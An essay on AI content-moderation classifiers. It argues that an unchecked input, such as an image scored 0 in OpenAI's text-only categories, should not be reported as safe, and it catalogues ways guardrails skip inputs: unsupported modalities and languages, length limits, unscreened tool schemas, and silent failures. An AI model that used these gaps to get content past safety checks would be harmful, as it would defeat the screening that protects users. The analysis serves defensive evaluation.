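# Why safety classifiers should distinguish an unchecked input from a safe one

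## What a harm classifier reports, and what its zeros mean

A harm classifier is a model or service that judges whether content falls into listed categories of harm, such as hate, violence or self-harm. Social media platforms use harm classifiers to filter posts, and companies that build products on AI models use them to screen users' requests and the models' outputs. OpenAI offers developers a free one that takes text, images or both, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. A higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in the category.

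If a developer sends this service a photograph with no caption, it returns thirteen scores. Six are based on the photograph. The other seven are for categories that the service can assess only in text, and each of those will be 0, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the service. Hate is one of the seven. If the service could check the photograph for hate and found none, that score would also be close to 0. A program that treats a low score as permission to publish will therefore publish the photograph whether or not the service checked it for hate.

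### Scores, thresholds and flags

A harm classifier gives each category a number called a score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), which announced the current model, describes its scores as calibrated, meaning that they should behave like probabilities. If they do, about 30 of every 100 items that score 0.3 for hate break OpenAI's policy on hate.

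To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold to compare it with. The result is a flag, the yes-or-no verdict for that category. OpenAI chooses the thresholds for its own service and returns a flag for each category, plus an overall flag that is true if any category flag is true. It does not publish the thresholds, as one participant complained in *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. They seem to differ between categories. The developer who started the thread had an image flagged for violence at a score of 0.35, while in the guide's sample output the graphic violence flag is false at a score of 0.38.

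A classifier that has assessed an item can still get it wrong, either by failing to flag something harmful (a missed harm) or by flagging something harmless (a false alarm). Lowering the threshold for flagging reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. The usual measure of missed harms is recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.

Recall can be poor even in a system built for a single purpose. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, discuss the figures that OpenAI published for a separate classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material in images. Its main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported, so it missed nearly four in ten of the first group. These failures are serious, but the classifier did check each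 image for the harm, and its developers can count the errors and work on them. In the photograph example, the service returned seven zeros without checking the photograph for those harms.

Harm classifiers can sit at several points between a user and an AI model. OpenAI says its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, uses text classifiers to screen the request before generation begins, image classifiers to screen any pictures the user supplies, and a final check on the generated image before the user sees it. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also request moderation scores for both the user's input and the model's output. According to a November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, the model still generates its answer as normal, and the developer should review the moderation results before showing the answer to anyone. The service supplies scores and flags, but the developer's program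 determines how they are used, so it matters a good deal how that program interprets a 0.

### Seven categories for text only

Modality is the form that content takes, such as text, image or audio. According to the model's specification page, *omni-moderation*, OpenAI's service does not assess audio or video. For images, it assesses six categories: violence, graphic violence, sexual content, and three kinds of self-harm content (depiction or encouragement, a speaker's stated intent, and instructions).

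OpenAI marks the remaining seven as "Text only":

- harassment, meaning harassing language towards any target
- threatening harassment, which adds violence or serious harm
- hate based on race, gender, religion, disability and similar attributes
- threatening hate
- illicit content, meaning advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts
- violent illicit content, which adds references to violence or to procuring a weapon
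- sexual content that includes someone under 18

At the launch in September 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was working to extend image support to more categories. More than two years later, it still lists the same seven categories as text-only and says they score 0 when a request contains only images.

A mistaken reading could do the most damage in the last category on the list, "sexual/minors". A developer who sees a 0 beside it could understandably think that the service looked for such content in the image and found none. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's page of advice for developers, warns that the category is text-only and that the service is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's newer guide adds that developers should not send suspected material of that kind to the general service at all. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), the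 separate image classifier that Rodriguez and colleagues discuss became available on November 16, 2026, but only to approved organizations, which can use it to prioritize images for human review.

The general "sexual" category covers images and would probably catch some of this material. But a site that permits adult content may well let a "sexual" flag pass, and its moderators would have no signal that the image called for a report to the authorities. Other text-only categories also partly overlap with categories that cover images, so a violent threat inside a picture might raise the violence score. No category that covers images applies to a racist caricature without violence or nudity.

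### The war-film frame

The guide includes a complete sample result for one image, a frame from a war film, submitted without text. The table lists the 13 results in order of score, with rounded values. Its last column shows another field the service returns, `category_applied_input_types`, which lists modalities for each category.

| Category | Modalities supported | Score | Flag | Applied input types |
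|---|---|---|---|---|
| violence | text and images | 0.860 | true | image |
| violence/graphic | text and images | 0.377 | false | image |
| harassment/threatening | text only | 0.00221 | false | (empty) |
| harassment | text only | 0.00116 | false | (empty) |
| self-harm | text and images | 0.00112 | false | image |
| self-harm/intent | text and images | 0.000626 | false | image |
| illicit | text only | 0.000523 | false | (empty) |
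| illicit/violent | text only | 0.00000037 | false | (empty) |
| hate | text only | 0.00000032 | false | (empty) |
| hate/threatening | text only | 0.00000025 | false | (empty) |
| sexual | text and images | 0.00000023 | false | image |
| sexual/minors | text only | 0.00000016 | false | (empty) |
| self-harm/instructions | text and images | 0.00000007 | false | image |

The first oddity is that none of the seven text-only categories has a score of 0, though all of them should under the guide's own rule for image-only requests. OpenAI does not explain the mismatch. The sample may come from an early build of the model, or the model may produce a number for every category and the service may only later have begun replacing the meaningless ones with 0. A third-party copy of the guide from September 2025, also titled *Moderation*, already contains both the rule and the sample.

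The scores don't distinguish assessed categories from unassessed ones either. Threatening harassment, which the service does not assess in images, has the third-highest score in the table. Harassment, also unassessed, scores just above self-harm, which is assessed, and an assessed category has the lowest score. A developer studying this sample would conclude that an unassessed category looks like any other category with a low score. The flags for all seven unassessed categories are "false", the same value the service returns when it checks for a harm and doesn't find it.

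The image in the forum thread scored exactly 0 in all seven text-only categories, as the rule predicts, and had small positive scores in the assessed ones, down to about 0.0001 for sexual content. An exact 0 might therefore be an informal but unreliable sign that no assessment took place. OpenAI does not reserve the value for that purpose, and software that rounds scores to four decimal places would also turn the war-film frame's score for sexual content into 0, even though that category was assessed.

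The developer in *Understanding category_scores moderation values* evidently did not think the zeros meant anything. To reduce false alarms, the developer asked about setting a separate threshold for each category, with "zero tolerance" for sexual content involving minors and for harassment, and more latitude for violence. That plan cannot work for images sent without text, because the first two categories score 0 whatever the image shows, and even a threshold that flags every score above 0 would flag none of them. The one reply discussed OpenAI's hidden thresholds at some length but did not mention that the service had never assessed the image for either harm.

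### One field with two descriptions

In the war-film sample, the applied-input-types field, shown in the last column of the table, is the only part of the result that separates the six assessed categories from the seven others. Its usefulness depends on what an empty list means, but OpenAI has described the field in two incompatible ways.

OpenAI's current guide defines each category's list as the input types that the category score "applies to". The technical reference for the service, OpenAI's *Moderations*, gives the same definition and allows only "text" in the lists for the seven text-only categories. On this reading, an empty list for hate means that the score applies to no part of the request, so the service did not assess the image for hate and the score beside the list carries no information.

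OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) gives the other description, that the model returns, "when relevant, the input type(s) that triggered each category." On this reading, an empty list for hate means that nothing in the request triggered the hate category, and a developer would naturally conclude that the image is safe. Under the first description, the same empty list means that the image's safety is unknown.

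The samples show that the field lists the inputs the service assessed for a category, not the inputs that triggered it. In the war-film result, the list for self-harm contains "image", although the score was about 0.001 and the flag was false. The launch announcement on the developer forum, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI wrote there that the field indicates which modalities the model took into account, and the sample in that post lists both text and image for sexual content at a score of about 0.000001.

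Still, a developer would have to compare the documentation with the samples to discover this. The September 2025 copy of the guide, *Moderation*, also described the field incorrectly, as containing information on "which input types were flagged". OpenAI has since corrected the guide.

Developers may also never look at the field. OpenAI advises them to use the overall flag for a first decision and then inspect the category flags and scores, but this advice does not mention the applied input types. The guide's example programs for scoring a generated response print only the overall flags, except the Ruby one, which prints the whole moderation result. The programs that print only the flags do check for an error, which the service can return when a moderation step fails to complete. So a developer who copies them will notice if the whole check failed, but not if a completed check skipped seven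 categories.

### Safe, unchecked and uncertain

A flag of false can mean that content is safe, uncertain or unchecked. Content is safe with respect to a category if a competent assessment found harm to be unlikely. It is uncertain if an assessment did not settle the question, for instance because the score fell close to the threshold. It is unchecked if no competent assessment took place, whatever score the service returned.

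The war-film frame is flagged "false" for sexual content, graphic violence and hate, but the flag means something different in each category. The frame is safe with respect to sexual content, since the service assessed the image and gave a score of about two in ten million. For graphic violence, it is better described as uncertain, because a calibrated score of 0.377 amounts to more than a one-in-three chance that the frame breaks the policy. For hate, the frame is unchecked.

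"Safe" in this sense is a finding, and it can be wrong, as the recall figures for the child-safety classifier show. Its value depends on how good the assessment was, which is why the definitions require a competent one. In the June 2026 note, OpenAI reports performance in every category as the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones across all thresholds. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and all of them are for text. OpenAI does not say in the note how well the model handles images in the six categories that accept them. It seems fair to count those categories as assessed for images, since OpenAI states that the model supports them, but a developer has less reason to trust a low score for a picture than the same score for a sentence.

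None of these words applies to a request as a whole, because the service can treat parts of a request differently. The sample in OpenAI's launch announcement combines the sentence "I want to kill them!" with a photograph of a crowd in a street. The score for hate is about 0.011, the flag is false, and the list of applied input types contains only "text". The service checked the sentence for hate but not the photograph, yet it returned one score and one flag for both. This case is harder to spot than the image-only request because the score is not 0 and the list is not empty. If a user attaches a harmless caption to a hateful picture, the developer should expect a low but nonzero score for hate that describes only the caption.

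A classifier's coverage is therefore best written as the set of pairs it can assess, each consisting of a harm category and a part of an input. For OpenAI's service, coverage includes hate in text, violence in text and violence in images, but not hate in images. A pair may go unchecked for reasons other than an unsupported modality, and a part can be smaller than a modality, such as one picture among several or one page of a long document. The service assesses an insulting message for harassment if the user types it, but if the user sends only a screenshot of the message, the service doesn't check it for harassment and returns a score of 0.

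## Why an unchecked zero is no evidence of safety

The score of 0 for harassment in that screenshot should leave the developer exactly as worried about harassment as before. A result is evidence that content is safe only if safe content is more likely than harmful content to produce it. When a check does not run, safe and harmful content produce the same result, so that result is no evidence of safety. The probability of harm stays at the prior, which is the probability that an item is harmful before any check.

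The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the probability that an item is harmful divided by the probability that it is safe:

odds of harm after the result = odds of harm before it × (probability of the result if harmful ÷ probability of the result if safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of harm, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

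### What a clean result is worth

Suppose 3% of the images posted on a site are hateful, and the site has a classifier that can assess images for hate. It flags 90% of hateful images and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It therefore returns "not flagged" for 10% of hateful images and 95% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Before the check, the odds that an image is hateful are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.0033, so an image that passes the check has a 0.32% probability of being hateful.

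At the same rates, 100,000 images would include 3,000 hateful ones and 97,000 harmless ones. The classifier would let through 300 of the hateful images and 92,150 of the harmless ones, so 300 of the 92,450 unflagged images would be hateful. Of the 7,550 images it flagged, 2,700 would be hateful, or about 36%.

If the site instead sends those 100,000 images to OpenAI's service without any text, all of them should score 0 for hate. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the unflagged images include all 3,000 hateful ones. An unflagged image therefore has a 3% probability of being hateful, about nine times the probability after a real check.

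Even a mediocre check provides some evidence of safety. If recall were 61.3%, the lowest figure cited earlier for OpenAI's child-safety classifier, and the false-alarm rate were still 5%, a clean result would lower the probability that an image is hateful from 3% to about 1.2%. The benefit disappears only when recall falls to the false-alarm rate. A classifier that flags 5% of hateful images and 5% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even if it runs on every image, a clean result leaves the probability at 3%, the same as for an unchecked image.

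A developer who knows that an account has posted hateful images before, or that this image has a high violence score, should raise the prior above the site's average. Attackers can also raise it by choosing a form that the classifier cannot assess, but the zero itself is uninformative in all of these cases.

### The net and the underpowered trial

The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of mistake with a story, reproduced on MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics. A scientist who studies fish casts a net and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea has plenty of smaller creatures that the net can't catch. The scientist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish." Eddington was writing about the limits of physics, and the net stood for our senses and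 intellectual equipment, but the story also fits a harm classifier well.

The catch is some evidence that all sea creatures have gills, because the net could have brought up a large creature without them. But it is no evidence that the sea has no one-inch fish, because the net could not have caught any. Similarly, a low violence score from OpenAI's service is some evidence that a photograph is not violent, but the 0 for hate is no evidence that it is not hateful, because the service does not check photographs for hate.

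In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. On that measure, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is too simple. A post on Econlib, an economics website, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying the opposite, that absence of evidence is always evidence of absence. He argues that a hypothesis's probability before a test is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result, so if one result would raise it, the other must lower it. The drop may be slight, as with fossils, one of Sober's examples, which form so rarely that failing to find one is only weak evidence that a species never existed.

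Yudkowsky's rule is correct, and it agrees with the argument about zeros because it applies only where a test had some chance of coming out the other way. In the example, the 3% prior is the average of 36% for the flagged images and 0.32% for the rest, weighted by group size. When the check cannot run, nothing is flagged, so the unflagged group is the whole collection and its average is 3%.

The problem also arises, less obviously, when a test runs but is too weak to find anything. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial comparing octreotide and sclerotherapy, two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. If a worthwhile difference between the treatments existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Under the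 usual threshold for significance, it would have had about the same chance if the treatments were equally good. A nonsignificant result was therefore about equally likely in either case, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

Altman and Bland also describe how such misreadings delayed recognition of streptokinase as a treatment for heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials of drugs of its type had found a significant effect, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" of a harm to ask first whether there is any information at all. OpenAI's documentation shows that there is none for the hate category when the input is a photograph.

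### Whether one number can express ignorance

An unchecked image in the example has a 3% probability of being hateful. An image that a classifier examined and found neither clearly harmless nor very suspicious might have the same probability. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether these two cases need different representations, and the answer affects what a classifier should return.

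Dempster–Shafer theory represents an unchecked input differently from a safe one. Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (Dempster, 2007) gives every assertion three probabilities that add up to 1: one for the assertion, one against it, and one for "don't know". An ordinary Bayesian analysis is the special case in which "don't know" is always 0. For the assertion "this image is hateful", an unchecked image gets (0, 0, 1). A score of 0, taken as a probability, would be (0, 1, 0), meaning certainty that the image is not hateful.

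The theory assigns weight to sets of possibilities without having to divide that weight among the members of each set. Shafer called the resulting measure of support for an assertion a belief function. The method is useful when a classifier has checked only part of a request. One example is the sentence and crowd photograph in OpenAI's launch announcement, which scored about 0.011 for hate on the basis of the sentence alone. If we treat that score as a probability, the weight is 0.011 that the sentence is hateful and 0.989 that it is harmless, and there is no evidence either way about the photograph. The probability for the assertion "this request contains hate" is therefore 0.011, since a hateful sentence would be enough to make it true. The probability against it is 0, because the photograph could still be hateful, and the remaining 0.989 is assigned to "don't know".

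Subjective logic, a later system by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, adds one more number. His paper *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* defines an "opinion" as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, plus a fourth number that determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the assertion. Multiplying the uncertainty by the fourth number and adding the belief gives an ordinary probability. That early paper set the fourth number by counting possibilities, so every unchecked image would have a 50% chance of being hateful, because it either is or isn't. Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2013) uses base rates instead. With a base rate of 3%, an unchecked image has the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.03) and a 3% probability of being hateful.

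Jøsang argues that a single probability cannot express "I don't know". A probability of 0.5 for heads on a fair coin reflects good knowledge of the coin, while 0.5 for life on some distant planet may reflect almost none. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) similarly argues that classical probability cannot model ignorance about one case when the only information is about a group. The 3% in the example is this kind of group information, since it describes the site's images in general and nobody has examined this one.

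Bayesians reply that a prior is enough. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, objects that a belief function measures the probability that the evidence proves an assertion, while people making decisions usually want the probability that the assertion is true. An engineer repairing a circuit, for example, wants to know how likely it is that a component is faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence proves it faulty. The objection has some force in moderation. If a program sorted images by only the first of Dempster's three numbers, unchecked images would score 0 and go to the bottom of the review queue, which would repeat the mistake of treating them as safe.

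Pearl returned to the subject in a 1999 email discussion, arguing that someone who knows nothing about one fact should give a second fact a probability between the two values it would have if the first were true or false. In the example, the probability that an unchecked image is hateful must therefore lie between 0.32% and 36%, the values for the two possible results of the missing check. Zero is below that range, so anyone who reads the 0 as a probability is treating the image as safer than if it had passed the check.

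Bayesians also have an answer to the coin and the planet. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a paper from the late 1980s, argues that the model that produces a probability already contains information about how accurate that probability is. Suppose two images are both at 3%, the first because nobody has checked it and the second after a check. Running the check on the first would move it to 0.32% or 36%, while repeating it on the second would change nothing. A Bayesian with the full model can see that difference without a separate number for ignorance.

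A developer who receives a score from OpenAI does not have the full model, and a 3% on its own would look the same whether or not the input was checked. Bayesians may be right that a rational person needs only ordinary probabilities, but a classifier still has to return more than one number, or at least a note that no check took place.

A "don't know" may also need a recorded reason. Kathryn Laskey (2013) showed that two situations can have identical belief functions but different Bayesian probabilities, because belief functions leave out any evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. For example, a moderation classifier might skip one image because of an outage and another because the user had put the text into a screenshot. Both would be (0, 0, 1), but a Bayesian could reasonably be more suspicious of the second.

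A compromise is to use a range of probabilities, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) surveys. A site that knows only that between 1% and 6% of its images are hateful would keep that range for an unchecked image, and a clean check would lower it to between 0.11% and 0.67%. The starting range has to reflect some knowledge, because a range that covered every probability between 0 and 1 would stay that wide after any number of clean checks.

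The table shows what a classifier would report about hate in an image under each approach. It uses the figures from the example and does not account for classifier error.

| Approach | Checked, not flagged | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 3% prior | 0.32% | 3% |
| Dempster: for, against, "don't know" | (0.0032, 0.9968, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Jøsang: belief, disbelief, uncertainty, base rate | (0.0032, 0.9968, 0, 0.03) | (0, 0, 1, 0.03) |
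| Range, prior of 1% to 6% | 0.11% to 0.67% | 1% to 6% |

*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, which proposes a revised version of Shafer's calculus, concedes that critics attacked the original for good reasons and that mainstream applied probability hardly uses it. But the case against the unchecked zero doesn't depend on belief functions, since the two images also differ in the plain Bayesian row.

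### Objections

The best guess for an unchecked input is the prior probability of harm, which is low because most content is harmless, but is not 0. For a rare harm, 0 is numerically close to the prior, but checked and unchecked content still differ in risk. If only one image in 1,000 is hateful, a clean result from the classifier in the example lowers the probability to about one in 9,500, so an unchecked image is more than nine times as likely to be hateful as one that passed the check. Whether that difference matters depends on how bad the harm is, and a site may reasonably decide to publish an unchecked image when the harm is both rare and mild.

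Zero is also an especially bad guess if more evidence arrives later. Suppose users report an image, and such reports are 50 times as likely for a hateful image as for a harmless one. The reports would raise a prior probability of 3% to about 61%, but a prior of 0 would stay at 0, because multiplying odds of 0 by any likelihood ratio gives 0. The right prior differs from one site to another, so OpenAI could not easily fill it in. It could instead report that it made no assessment and let each developer supply a figure.

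A stronger objection, to the second premise, is that a model trained to recognise hate in text may have learned something about hateful images, even though its developer doesn't support using it on images. The small positive scores in the war-film sample leave this possibility open. If such scores tended to be higher for harmful images, they would be evidence about whether an image is harmful.

The strength of that evidence is unknown, though, because interpreting a score requires an estimate of how often harmful and harmless images receive it. OpenAI's accuracy figure for hate, 0.790, covers only text. Any hidden skill at judging images might be slight. With 20% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, for example, a clean result would lower the probability of harm only from 3% to about 2.5%. The model might even score harmless images higher than harmful ones, for instance by reacting to the slogans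 on an anti-racist poster and missing a coded racist meme. If the service follows its documented rule and returns 0 for every image, the score gives the developer no information about the image, whatever the model can detect.

Image figures are also missing for the six categories that do support images, so developers who depend on those categories would benefit from testing them on their own images.

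The zeros can still mislead people even though OpenAI documents the rule. A developer who knows that a request contained only an image, and remembers which categories cover images, will not be misled. But programs act on the numbers, so someone has to write that knowledge into each program as a special case. OpenAI also recommends the category flags and scores for logs, audit trails and human-review queues, where the people who see them may never have read the guide.

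Once that knowledge is lost, a reader cannot recover the right probability for a given image. Suppose half of the 100,000 images in the example went through the real check and half went unchecked, and the log records both the images that passed and the unchecked ones only as "not flagged". About 1.7% of the unflagged images are then hateful. That is more than five times the true rate for the images that passed the check and little more than half the true rate for the unchecked ones.

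## The ways an input goes unchecked

OpenAI's service does not check photographs for hate because it supports that category only in text, but a check can fail to happen for other reasons too. Before a harm classifier can competently assess one part of an input for one harm, seven conditions have to hold:

1. The classifier has a category for the harm.
2. The category is switched on.
3. The part reaches the classifier.
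4. The classifier supports the part's modality.
5. The classifier supports the part's language.
6. The part is within the classifier's limits on length and size.
7. The check finishes and produces a verdict.

If any condition fails, that part of the input is unchecked for that harm. Several conditions can fail together, as with a three-hour recording in an unsupported language. Counting only the first failed condition on the list gives each case a single cause. A classifier can meet all seven conditions and still be almost unable to tell whether the input is harmful, which is harder to notice.

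### Categories that are missing or switched off

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists four categories of harm for the filters on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists four for the Gemini models: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Neither list includes misinformation, such as a chatbot's false announcement that an election has been postponed. The results therefore have no misinformation field that could show a misleading 0, but a developer could still take an unflagged answer to be harmless.

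*UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested classifiers on harms that fit standard categories poorly. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues took questions written by experts in six African countries and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each one. They then generated conversations in which an assistant either follows or breaks the rules. The themes included misinformation and expert advice as well as hate speech.

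On the English conversations, two classifiers with fixed categories, NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3, had F1 scores of 36.9 and 50.2. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Three classifiers that read the rules during each check scored between 82.1 and 97.3. However, CultureGuard, which also has fixed categories, scored 86.8. The models also differ in size and training, so the missing categories may not explain the whole difference.

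An input can also go unchecked because the filter for its category is off. Google's four filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and the developer receives no scores from a filter that is off. (Separate filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information always run.) According to Google's *Safety settings*, categories that a developer does not set stay at this default, so someone who sets a threshold only for hate speech leaves the other three filters off. The BLOCK_NONE setting also lets harmful answers through, but it still returns scores, so the developer has a record of what the filter found.

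Sometimes a setting unrelated to safety leaves an input unchecked. Google's Model Armor, which screens the inputs and outputs of AI models, lets customers require that their data be processed within one region. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for September 4, 2026, customers in Melbourne and Seoul who turned on this requirement could use only the filter for sensitive data. Google made the filters for hate and other harms available in Melbourne 20 days later.

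### Parts that never reach the classifier

Many AI models can use tools, which are programs for tasks such as searching the web or sending an email. The model chooses a tool by reading each one's name, description and schema, which lists the information the tool needs. When a developer requests moderation scores with a generated response, OpenAI checks what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, if these appear in the conversation. It does not check tool names, descriptions or schemas. This matters little if the developer wrote them, but those of a tool from an outside supplier can contain text the developer has never read.

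Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a toolkit that lets developers attach their own checks to an AI agent. ("Guardrail" is the industry's usual name for a harm classifier or other check that screens a model's inputs or outputs.) The input guardrail screens the user's prompt at the start of a run. It skips messages marked as coming from peers, and Pydantic warns: "Do not treat peer messages as checked user input." It also treats any conversation history the developer passes in as trusted.

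An agent's tool inputs and outputs go unchecked unless the developer adds a separate tool guardrail. Even then, the guardrail cannot check tools such as web search when they run on the model provider's servers. If a developer misspells a tool's name in the list of tools to guard, that tool is left unguarded, and the toolkit warns of the mismatch only after a run finishes successfully.

Timing can cause a similar gap. If an application streams an answer to the user as the model writes it, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the answer is complete. The user will have read most of the text before it is checked.

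### Unsupported modalities and languages

Like OpenAI, other companies have left out whole modalities. Microsoft's filters do not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Google's Model Armor did not screen images until June 25, 2026, when Google launched the feature as a preview. Pydantic's input guardrail converts a prompt with attachments into text before running the developer's check, so the check never receives the image itself.

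Amazon's cloud division, AWS, warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its guardrails are "ineffective" in languages they do not support. The supported languages depend partly on which tier the customer chooses. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes an older Classic tier that supports English, French and Spanish, and a Standard tier that supports many more.

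Even within the Standard tier, support varies with the type of check. Hausa, Igbo, Xhosa and Zulu are on the list for denied topics (subjects the customer has chosen to block) but not the one for general content filters. The service can therefore check a Zulu message for a denied topic but has no competent check for other harmful content. Yoruba is on neither list. For most listed languages, "supported" means that AWS has tested its models in the language but has not tuned them for it.

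### Limits and failures

Model Armor screens up to 65,536 tokens of text, or about 262,000 characters, for hate and similar harms. It skips files and images larger than 4 MB and checks only the first 256 links in a prompt or response. If text exceeds the token limit and the filter finds nothing, Google Cloud returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED instead of NO_MATCH_FOUND, the result for fully screened text. If the filter finds something, the result is a match regardless of length, which makes sense because one hateful sentence is enough to make a document hateful. Google's page on limits lists no such status for links after the 256th.

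A length limit can cut off the part of an input that a classifier is meant to check. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) includes a test of whether guardrails can spot answers that a source passage does not support. Each input contained the passage, then a question, then the answer. A limit of 256 tokens cut off the question and answer in over 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and in all of the longer ones, so the guardrail classified those inputs without receiving the answer.

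Checks can also fail while running. If Microsoft's filters are down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering." The response includes the usual success code, the model's text, and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". A program that reads only the code and the text will handle the answer as if it had been filtered.

Some classifiers are language models, and they can finish without giving a usable verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model GPT-oss-20B, when set to reason at length, ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports that about 40% of outputs from the classifier WildGuard were unreadable when the inputs were around 32,000 words long.

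### Missing and inapplicable

Recording an unchecked result is like recording a missing value in a database, which designers have long had to do. Edgar Codd, who invented the relational model of databases, distinguishes two kinds of missing value in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990). A value is "missing but applicable" if it exists but the database does not have it, such as the price a supplier charges for a part. A value is "missing and inapplicable" if there is nothing to record, such as the name of an unmarried employee's spouse.

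Codd gave the two cases separate marks with different rules. Anyone with permission to update a column may replace the first mark once the value arrives. Replacing the second takes special authorization, because recording a sales commission for an employee who sells nothing could damage the database's integrity.

A request to OpenAI's service that contains only an image involves both cases. Hate in text is inapplicable because there is no text. Hate in the image is applicable, since the image might be hateful, but the result is missing. The service returns a single 0 for both, which is harmless for the text but doesn't tell the developer whether the image is hateful.

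Suppose a classifier checks only text for hate, and a user sends a meme with a racist slogan drawn into the image. The meme's hate score is missing, but the hate category still applies even though the user sent no text. Whether a category applies should depend on whether the input could carry the harm, and a reader sees the same words whether the slogan is typed or drawn.

Until a classifier examines a photograph of a landscape, the file could show anything, so its harassment score is also missing but applicable. If a competent examination finds only mountains, the right result is a low harassment score, which is a finding of safety. Even a real landscape can be threatening in context, for example if a stalker sends a picture of the view from the recipient's house.

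"Inapplicable" is therefore best kept for parts that the request does not contain, since a program can establish that a part is absent without interpreting the content. Codd similarly notes that the job category in an employee's record will often show that a commission does not apply. Limiting "inapplicable" this way would produce many "missing" results for holiday photographs that nobody is worried about. Those results would be accurate, and a site could still ignore them if it judged the prior probability of harm to be low enough. The marks cannot help with a harm for which the classifier has no category, because the result has no field for them.

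### Declared and silent gaps

Most of the gaps described so far are declared gaps, where the provider knows in advance that its classifier cannot competently assess certain inputs. The provider cannot predict a particular timeout, but it can detect one as soon as it happens. In a silent gap, the classifier runs normally and returns an ordinary score, but has little skill on inputs of that kind. Nobody knows about a silent gap until someone tests for it. The likelihood ratio can measure how much skill the classifier lacks.

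A provider may document a gap without showing it in the results, as OpenAI does with its zeros. Model Armor used to have the same problem. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* said that text over the token limit made detection less accurate, "but no error is returned." Google added a skip status for such text in July 2025.

Removing a reported gap can also create an unreported one. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the language the developer had specified differed from the one it detected. It now relies on the developer's label, so a mislabelled message is checked in the wrong language instead of being skipped. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* found that removing the 256-token cutoff did not fix the guardrails that compared inputs by their general meaning. They scored between about 0.46 and 0.56 on a measure where guessing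 scores 0.5.

### Hate without slurs

English text is the best-supported input, but classifiers have weak spots there too. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. One of their datasets, Civil Comments, contains long comments with explicit hate. Another, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, focuses on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or coded references instead of slurs.

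The table shows the share of hateful items that each service missed. The last two columns show the probability that an unflagged item is hateful, calculated from those shares and the services' false-alarm rates, assuming that 3% of all items are hateful.

| Service | Missed, explicit | Missed, implicit | Risk if unflagged, explicit | Risk if unflagged, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 25.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
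| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 22.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 53.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 42.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 55.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

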